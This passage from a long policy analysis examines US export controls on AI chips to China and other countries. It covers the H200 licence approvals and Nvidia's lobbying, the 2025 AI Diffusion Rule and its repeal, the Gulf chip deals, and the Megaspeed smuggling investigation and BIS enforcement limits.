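Together the four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire, the former official who compared the American and allied equipment rules, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But only Tencent, which accounts for 17% of the total, was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon had named the other three in February but soon withdrew that list. The list also mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not by itself forbid exports.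 These points weaken the charge that BIS ignored the list, but barely for Tencent, which had been on it for a year and received the most chips of the four.

Approval has not guaranteed delivery. In the released records, DiDi's orders and the others were approved but "not shipped". About ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 by May 2026, but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had begun but were "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended that month, and Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its August forecast.

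Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. That sum covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000.

| Stage | AI chips |
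|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS | about 880,000 |
| Reported limit on what Beijing might let in, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia, August to October 2026 | about 80,000 (estimate) |

The licence data are consistent with Nvidia's near-zero revenue because BIS had allowed far more sales than took place, and in 2026 Beijing's limit was tighter than BIS's. CNA, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told companies they could have small quantities of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for running the models.

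CNA also reports, citing two unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion, over seven times the revenue Nvidia reported from licensed sales to China that quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, other companies may have bought them elsewhere, or the sources may be wrong. Meeks says Teter told lawmakers that he knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they arrived in China, so Nvidia may not know where all of them are.

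On November 17, 2026, Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling, and the board reinstated him on November 23. An analyst told Agence France-Presse that the company seemed to want to reassure regulators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The halt also cost Nvidia little while Beijing was holding up imports.

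Nvidia's influence over the speed of licensing is harder to judge. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*; see also Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Nvidia says the review took more than half a year, close to the median wait of 210 days that exporters to China reported to CSIS. Even with the BIS head pushing, then, Nvidia does not seem to have waited much less than other applicants. But it did get an answer on a product that BIS had until then refused to license, while other companies' China applications were reportedly stuck because there was no policy for handling them.

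### Would exclusion give Huawei a protected market?

Nvidia's case for selling to China goes beyond its own revenue. Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone. If they can't buy American ones, Huawei gets their money, their engineers' advice on how to improve its products, and programmers who learn to write for its chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei could then use a secure home market to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's in other countries. Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in April 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that he also argues exports keep foreigners dependent on American technology and pay for research. Kessler gave a similar reason for the H200 rule,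 saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security press release.

This argument is strongest on software. A company that has written years of code for CUDA would have to do a lot of work to move to Huawei, and a ban gives it a reason to do that work once and for all. Park's model of chip bans predicts a similar result, in which a competitor survives after the ban ends because someone has already paid for its upgrade.

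Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, answers that Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap. In 2025 he estimated that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, would produce only 200,000 of one of Huawei's main AI processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million processors. If Chinese companies want a million chips and Huawei can make only 200,000, Huawei will sell all 200,000 whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Nvidia's sales would then take nothing from Huawei and give China up to 800,000 chips that it would otherwise lack.

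The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long Huawei's production will stay limited. Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's computing power if factories are the bottleneck, but they would slow Huawei down if it could make more chips and lacked customers. Moolenaar's estimate is old, and it ignores that a shortage lets Huawei charge more and invest the extra revenue. But the market in late 2026 still looked short of chips. Servers with eight H200s sold unofficially in mainland China for about $900,000, roughly three times the price of a year earlier, and CNA reports that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200 in some respects.

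Beijing's conduct partly supports each side. By restricting Nvidia's chips, Beijing has created the protected market that Nvidia warned about, and an American licence cannot open it. But Chinese officials also seem to share Huang's view that open competition would hurt Huawei, since they would otherwise have little reason to restrict the chips.

There is less evidence for Huang's claim that China will not accept weakened chips. The H20 did sell poorly after July 2025, but Chinese companies later ordered millions of the weaker RTX Pro 5500. They evidently buy weakened chips when they can't get enough of anything better.

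Opponents also worry less about Huawei than about what China could do with more computing power. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that H200 sales would "supercharge" Beijing's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing also disputed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. If the American lead is secure, there is less need to sell chips to slow Huawei.

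Some proposals try to meet both concerns. Moolenaar suggested a rolling limit set slightly above the best chip that China can make in large numbers, together with a cap on China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's, according to Business Standard's *US lawmaker urges tighter AI chip exports to curb China's military edge* (2025). Nvidia could then compete with Huawei's actual products, and the limit would rise as Huawei improved. The H200 would probably have exceeded that limit, at least for training. Suppliers would also have a new incentive to make Huawei's chips look better, because that would let them sell stronger chips.

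### Why Trump approved the H200

Huang had unusual access to the decision-makers, including meetings with Trump. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's lobbying budget grew fast and that Teter sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler several times a day. A former Commerce official told CBS that Nvidia's efforts had led the department to put the company's success ahead of national security. Nvidia replied that Teter is forthright and respectful. Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips would discourage China from building its own, according to an Axios account summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?* Most of these sources are anonymous, and they spoke after the scandal over Huang, when officials had good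 reason to distance themselves from the decision.

Nvidia also gave money. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, listed $1 million for Trump's inauguration, $1 million for a dinner with him at Mar-a-Lago and a pledge of $25 million for his White House ballroom. She asked whether this was why the administration had let the chips go to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had reportedly told lawmakers two days earlier that the ballroom gift came before the H200 approval. The order of events is consistent with the approval being a reward but does not establish that it was. Several other technology companies gave to the ballroom, and the inauguration gift did not stop BIS from restricting the H20 three months later.

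Some of Trump's advisers wanted the sales for their own reasons. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, argued publicly that letting China buy older American chips would keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market. Like the officials of the 1990s who wanted to "run faster", Sacks and Hassett could hold this view without caring about Nvidia's profits. But Nvidia had been making the same argument for years, and it is hard to tell how much the company influenced them.

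Trade policy is the other main explanation. The H20 restriction came during the tariff fight of April 2025, its reversal during the truce that followed, and the H200 approval weeks after Trump met Xi in South Korea. Trump's wish for a deal can explain why he was ready to relax some control on China, but it explains less well why he chose the one on chips. Beijing had been telling its companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, gave no clear answer when Trump offered the H200, and then held up the imports. Nvidia wanted the approval much more visibly than Beijing did. By contrast, China bargained hard for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which was clearly in its interest.

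The 25% share gave Trump another reason to agree. AMD got the same terms as Nvidia, and the TPP limit fits AMD's chip more closely, so officials did not write the policy for Nvidia alone. They also refused much of what Nvidia wanted. They allowed no Blackwell sales to China and rejected about three-quarters of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship.

The best evidence of Nvidia's influence is how closely the decision matched its request. After the H20, the obvious compromise was another weakened chip. Huang told Senate Republicans that China would not accept one, and within a week Trump had approved the H200, an unmodified chip with 6.7 times the H20's computing power. Trade talks, tariff revenue and his advisers' theories could each have led Trump to approve some chip, but of the known influences, Huang's request best explains why he approved the H200.

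## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

Until 2025, most countries could buy as many American AI chips as they could pay for. On January 13 of that year, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced that exports of the most advanced chips to any country would need a licence or a formal exemption. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the reasons: advanced AI models could help people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, McGuire, the former export control official, describes the simpler aim of having as much of the world's AI computing as possible "in data centers that we trust".

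Nvidia and Oracle criticized the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it, but the Biden administration went ahead. Four months later, the Trump administration abandoned the rule, two days before the May 15 compliance deadline. Because the suppliers' argument had already failed with one administration, their opposition may not fully explain the reversal.

### Who could buy how much

BIS sorted the world into three groups:

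- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy chips for use there without a licence, after certifying that they would follow the rules.
- About two dozen places such as China, Russia and Iran, where BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- Everyone else, well over 100 countries. India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were all in this middle group.

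Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so:

- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s for the whole country over three years
- about 99,800 if its government gave Washington security assurances, for which BIS could double the cap.

Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licences. For comparison, the AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in Memphis by late 2024. The cap was measured in computing power rather than number of chips, so more powerful chips used it up faster. Nvidia's B200s count for about 36,000 TPP each, so a country could import only some 22,000 of them.

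A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and BIS (2025) counted only licensed chips towards the national cap.

Large data-centre operators could avoid the national caps by applying for one of two authorisations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips would not count towards the host country's cap.

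A "universal" authorisation was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. It let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, but they could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the favoured countries and at most 7% in any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total AI computing power in the United States.

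A "national" authorisation covered one country at a time, and companies from the middle group could apply too. Its cap rose from 633 million TPP per company in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). The company had to give BIS a list of its customers, and its government generally needed an agreement with Washington. Holders of either authorisation had to meet security standards based on FedRAMP High, which the American government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. They also had to remove Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from their supply chains.

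BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published the weights. BIS would raise this threshold whenever a published model exceeded it. It would normally refuse to let companies from outside the favoured countries have the controlled weights.

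The national cap would not have stopped a country from training a model of that size. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so 49,900 of them running at 40% of full speed would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations. But one organisation would have had to control nearly all the country's chips, and the licensing system gave BIS a chance to prevent that.

### Chip sellers and Oracle

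Nvidia, the loudest critic among the chip companies, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and said that it covered technology already found in gaming computers and would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. AMD also opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by TecEx, warned that the rule would cede "strategic markets to our competitors".

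Nvidia's immediate loss might have been small. In early 2025 the company could sell nearly every advanced chip it made, so a chip that BIS kept out of Malaysia would probably have gone to an American cloud company. Nvidia's longer-term interest was in having many customers. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and a rule that steered supply towards such companies would have made Nvidia more dependent on buyers that were also becoming its competitors.

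Oracle, a cloud company much smaller than Amazon, Microsoft or Google, made the most detailed case against the rule, in three essays by its executive vice president, Ken Glueck. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) argued that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones and make up for their lower performance by using more of them. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) added that American cloud companies keep possession of their chips and know where they are, so a customer cannot secretly ship them to China. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) discussed the percentage limits.

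Glueck's best objection is that the limits had little to do with security risk. An operator that installed more chips in the United States, even for video games, could then place more in Saudi Arabia. But the risk from a given number of chips in Saudi Arabia does not depend on what the operator installs in the United States.

Glueck's arithmetic on the 7% limit is less convincing. Because 25 ÷ 7 is about 3.6, Glueck wrote that the rule effectively shrank the middle group to three and a half countries. But that is the fewest countries an operator could use for its full 25%, and it could also have put 1% in each of 25 countries. Glueck's earlier claim that the rule would shrink American companies' world chip market by 80% is also hard to believe, since the largest buyers were American companies that faced no cap on what they could install at home.

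### Why size mattered to cloud companies

Percentage limits allow a large company more chips abroad than a small one. Take two invented American operators, with computing power measured in H100s:

| | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Most it could place outside the United States | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Most it could place in the whole middle group | 250,000 | 25,000 |
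| Most it could place in one country of that group | 70,000 | 7,000 |

A customer in Malaysia who needed 20,000 chips could have rented them from the large operator, but the small one would have needed a separate national authorisation to supply them. This was a problem for Oracle, which had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia in October 2024. A Malaysian or Emirati cloud company could not get a universal authorisation.

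Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) described the result in the headline of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* as "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". Microsoft did have less reason to worry, because it planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year to June 2025, more than half of it in the United States, so the 50% limit would have been easy to meet. When BIS released the rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could comply with the rule's security standards.

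Microsoft soon lobbied to change the rule, though, which counts against the word "capture", since that implies Microsoft got the rule it wanted. In February 2025 Smith asked the new administration to keep the security standards and drop the caps on the middle group. That version would have suited Microsoft better than either the full rule or none, because smaller rivals would still have had to pay for the security. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Smith told the Senate in May that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that "they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. A company can also prefer no rule even if it would lose less than its rivals under one. Glueck, for Oracle, answered "we don't need a ride" to officials' claim that they were protecting large American cloud companies from foreign competition.

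The advantage over foreign companies also had limits. With a national authorisation, an Emirati operator could have had 320,000 H100s at home by 2027. An American operator limited to placing 7% of its chips in the Emirates would have needed over 4.5 million worldwide to match that. But the national authorisation was hard to get because it depended on diplomacy, and BIS promised a decision within 30 days only on complete applications for universal authorisation.

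Amazon objected through the Information Technology Industry Council, which also represents Microsoft and Meta. The council said the rule would set "arbitrary constraints" on sales abroad, according to TRT World's *Nvidia warns Biden's AI chip export caps could harm US, global markets*. Google told the White House in March 2025 that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. Amazon and Google rent out computing power in many middle-group countries and would have been directly responsible for the new audits and security work.

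Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, supported the controls in an April 2025 submission and wanted parts of them tightened. It asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip exemption, which smugglers could exploit by placing many small orders, and to spend more on enforcement. It also proposed letting countries in the middle group have more chips if their data centres were secure. Nvidia answered that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

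Anthropic's argument matches its commercial interests. It rents computing power and sells access to its models, so a chip that reaches a Chinese AI developer earns it nothing and helps a competitor. The control on model weights would also have been a small burden, because Anthropic does not publish its weights and can run its models in American cloud companies' data centres. The industry was divided over the rule. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that other AI companies besides Anthropic backed it. But most of the companies that sold chips or cloud services, and so would have had to apply the caps, opposed them.

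### The draft and the final text

Suppliers complained that BIS had not consulted them. But Glueck was describing the draft's contents in December, almost four weeks before BIS released the rule, so at least one supplier knew the draft well. Glueck's essays and a January Bloomberg report, summarised in Tweakers' *Nvidia bekritiseert Amerikaanse plannen voor uitbreiding chipexportbeperkingen*, make it possible to compare the draft with the released rule.

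| | Draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured countries besides the United States | 20, later 18 | 18 |
| National cap | About 50,000 chips | 790 million TPP (about 49,900 H100s) |
| Limits on operators | 50%, 25% and 7% | 50%, 25% and 7% |
| Published model weights | Exempt | Exempt |
| Time to comply | 60 days | 120 days, or a year for some security standards |

The list of favoured countries changed against the suppliers' wishes. Glueck had said 20 countries were too few, and BIS then removed Poland and Switzerland from the list. The exemption for published models was already in the December draft, so it was not a response to the public campaign.

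The exemption for small orders may have become looser between the draft and the final rule. Glueck described the draft as having country-specific caps, whereas the final rule set a limit for each buyer. But Glueck's summary of the draft may have been imprecise.

Only the time to comply clearly changed in the suppliers' favour. On January 5 Glueck had complained that 60 days would turn the cloud industry "upside down". BIS doubled the period to 120 days, explaining that companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it first. It did not attribute the change to anyone's objections, and the rule's complexity was reason enough to allow more time. Still, the extra 60 days turned out to be valuable, because under the draft companies would have had to comply from mid-March, when the new administration had been in office for less than two months.

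### Abandoned in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. It had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The law firm O’Melveny attributes the withdrawal to the industry's concerns about innovation and market access, and to harm to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

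The formal comments can't have mattered much. BIS made its decision before the comment period closed on May 15. It had 67 comments on its docket that week, and the companies had made their main arguments in public months earlier.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters had to rely on a press release saying they could ignore it, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that its promise had never covered chips for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed places, wherever the chips were sent. The licence requirement for those companies predated the Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026).

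The replacement was slow to arrive, and an early version might have pleased suppliers no better. In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft that set conditions by the size of an order, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval.
- Larger buyers would need advance permission and would have to accept American inspections.
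- An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would need assurances from its government and would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

These terms could have applied to buyers in Europe and Asia that the Diffusion Rule had favoured. Commerce withdrew the draft in March without explanation. An official said the draft had never got beyond an early stage, and Tom's Hardware suspects a disagreement within the government.

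BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. It removed the country groups, the control on model weights and the authorisations for data-centre operators, but kept an exemption for companies that make chips and servers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so chips built into foreign-made servers remain under American control. The government thus kept the authority it would need to impose new caps after suppliers had got rid of the old ones.

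### The Gulf agreements

After the rule's withdrawal, exporters still needed licences to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The United States had required these licences since 2023, partly because its officials feared that the chips would reach China. The two Gulf states had the money and energy for very large data centres, so their governments wanted a political agreement with Washington.

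Trump was in Riyadh the day BIS announced the withdrawal, and Jensen Huang joined him at an investment forum there. Nvidia announced it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company the Saudi state had just created. Two days later the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

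The Emirati technology company G42 would build the campus, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would run its data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the campus's first gigawatt, which they called Stargate UAE. Oracle had fought the Diffusion Rule harder than any other cloud company, and it became one of the main beneficiaries of what followed.

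The Biden administration had also wanted trusted American companies to run much of the computing abroad, but its 7% limit would have constrained a project of this size. American operators would have needed at least 5.7 million comparable chips worldwide to place one year's delivery of 400,000 chips in the UAE, and at least another 5.7 million for each further year's delivery.

The first large licences for Gulf companies were much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s to each of G42 and Humain. At 36,000 TPP per chip (the figure for the B200, which is slightly older and slower), that comes to about 1.26 billion TPP per company. This is more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country, but less than a company with a national authorisation could have held, which was 1.58 billion by the end of 2025 and 4.27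 billion a year later.

But Washington asked for different things in return. The Diffusion Rule required security measures and government assurances. According to Tom's Hardware, the licences that let Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, supply the two countries reportedly also required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. A fixed cap would have left the president less to bargain with. In July 2026 BIS issued a rule giving the UAE more favourable treatment, and under the November rule BIS will normally approve licences for AI chips there.

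### Suppliers, allies and a new president

The Biden administration heard essentially the same objections from the same companies and published the rule almost unchanged, so the companies' arguments were not enough without a change of administration. Nvidia seems to have understood this. In January 2025 it urged Biden not to "preempt incoming President Trump", and its statement on the rule praised Trump's first term.

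The new administration also acted against suppliers' wishes. In April 2025, a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it restricted Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Sales to friendly countries were easier to defend, and foreign governments sided with the suppliers on those. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, and the European Commission argued that all of them should be able to buy American chips without limits. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* praised the rule's design as a "technocratic tour de force" but also raised concerns about the burden on allies and partners. These governments would have had reason to complain without any prompting from companies.

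The Gulf states probably mattered more than the Europeans, because they could offer Trump investment as well as goodwill. The timing of his visit to the Gulf fits this explanation but does not prove it, since BIS had to act by May 15 anyway. Trump also did not need to repeal the rule to make an exception for the UAE, because the rule allowed governments to agree on higher caps and national authorisations. He could have kept the rule for the other countries, just as Microsoft had suggested keeping the security standards.

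Suppliers probably had the most influence on the decision to drop the whole framework instead of amending it. Foreign governments mainly wanted to leave the middle group or raise their own caps. Nvidia and Oracle objected to the system itself, including its complexity and paperwork, and Oracle had asked for Biden's successor to withdraw it entirely and start again with proper consultation. BIS's criticism of the rule as complex and bureaucratic is much closer to the companies' complaint than to the Europeans'. But a new administration hostile to its predecessor's regulations might have reached the same view without the suppliers. It also did not grant Oracle's request for consultation, because when BIS issued the replacement in November 2026, it again put the rule into effect before inviting comments.

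## Megaspeed and the policing of chip smuggling

The Diffusion Rule never took effect, so until November 2026 a company in Singapore or Malaysia could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence unless it was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Washington relied on sellers to notice which of these customers might pass the chips on to China. The largest buyer in South-east Asia was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities have investigated since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

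### From chip to data centre

Nvidia designs a chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A server maker such as Super Micro Computer builds several chips into a computer and sells it to a data-centre operator, directly or through distributors and resellers. The operator may then rent out the computer over a network.

| | What it can usually see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which server makers and approved buyers get its chips | Where a server goes after resale |
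| Server maker | Serial numbers and the first buyer | Whether that buyer keeps the server |
| Reseller | The next buyer and the delivery address | Who is behind that buyer |
| Data-centre operator | Where the server runs and who pays to use it | Who is behind the paying customer |
| BIS | Licence applications, and customs filings for goods leaving the United States | Sales that need no licence, especially of servers built abroad |

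Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the smuggling happens far down this chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He added that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up.

The makers of the ordinary chips in Russian drones say much the same, but Nvidia can check more easily. A rack of its B300 processors costs about $600,000 and needs a lot of power and cooling, so few companies can plausibly use hundreds of them. Nvidia also approves its Asian buyers in advance. It cut their number by more than half in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

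The same rack reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A smuggler who paid $600,000 per rack could lose nearly four in five racks on the way and still break even, ignoring other costs. The mark-up is far higher than the one Russia pays for restricted goods. Smuggling has evidently not come close to meeting Chinese demand, but profits this large will keep attracting smugglers.

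### How many chips get through

The available figures for smuggled AI chips measure different things, and none of them is a count. The firmest comes from a case in which Alan Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling. The scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The indictment of three people linked to Super Micro contains a larger figure, described in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally after the Trump administration tightened its controls.

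| | Value | Chips, at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu case, October 2024 to May 2025 | at least $160 million | 5,300 |
| Super Micro indictment, diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025 (alleged) | at least $510 million | 17,000 |
| Financial Times, 2025 | $1 billion | 33,000 |
| Super Micro indictment, everything the alleged middleman bought in 2024 and 2025 | about $2.5 billion | 83,000 |

*The number of chips is a rough conversion. It is probably too high for servers, which contain other expensive parts.*

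These amounts can't be added together, because the newspaper's billion may include some of the same shipments. American officials believe Chinese companies have obtained billions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware, mostly through South-east Asia, according to a Bloomberg account in Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, even $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, not far below the roughly 80,000 that Nvidia sold to China under licence from August to October 2026.

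Culper Research made a much bigger claim in May 2026, that China accounted for over 20% of revenue from computing products in Nvidia's 2026 financial year. That would be tens of billions of dollars. But Culper is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and its figure combines smuggling with sales to South-east Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been legal.

### Fewer than 200 agents

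BIS has fewer than 200 special agents to investigate breaches of all its controls, on everything from aircraft parts to lasers. Its enforcement budget is $122 million a year, about 0.1% of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the three months to October 2026. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

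Staff shortages also limit inspections. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks. BIS has 25 such posts, so each officer would have averaged about 65 checks that year, or more if some posts were vacant.

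The administration has asked for $301 million for enforcement in 2027. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the plan includes 290 new agents and more than 65 officers abroad. Congress had not approved the new agents by late November 2026. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, but the AI chip trade grew far faster.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called the penalties of earlier years "anemic" and presented the recent increase as a change of course. BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the 2026 fiscal year, but nearly all of it was on Applied Materials, so smugglers can infer little from these figures about their chance of getting caught.

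BIS has also lost staff time to other work. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that the Commerce Department moved some agents, three or four at a time, to Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. The department confirmed temporary assignments, citing serious threats against Lutnick, and said it had increased the number of BIS agents, but gave no figures. Nobody has shown that the transfers delayed a smuggling case. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including some experts on chips or enforcement.

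BIS is so small that it will miss many smugglers, whether or not suppliers pressure it. But it had already identified Megaspeed as a suspect and was investigating it, and adding a company to the Entity List takes a decision by senior officials, not hundreds of agents.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed borrowed from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, in 2024, and that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business as security.

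| | |
|---|---|
| 2024 | American authorities begin investigating Megaspeed, and Huang learns of the investigation |
| May 2025 | Huang says there is no evidence of AI chip diversion |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments |
| Late summer 2025 | Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, calls Kessler about the investigation |
| November 2025 | Huang again says there is no diversion |
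| December 2025 | Megaspeed says inspections have found no violations, and Nvidia promises to revisit its data centres |
| November 13, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says publicly that four agencies wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six linked companies, including Apex |
| December 3, 2026 | Huang tells the Senate that Nvidia's chips are being smuggled into China |

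Nvidia inspected Megaspeed, and Huang said at one point that it had examined all the company's sites and "counted" every unit. In his Senate testimony, however, he said Nvidia had got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that Teter then stopped sales. Infobae reports that Nvidia declined in November 2026 to say whether it had made the return visits it promised.

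Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. In Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*, Megaspeed calls itself a "compliant and legal company" and says that BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia all inspected it and found no illegal transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this. Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its processors.

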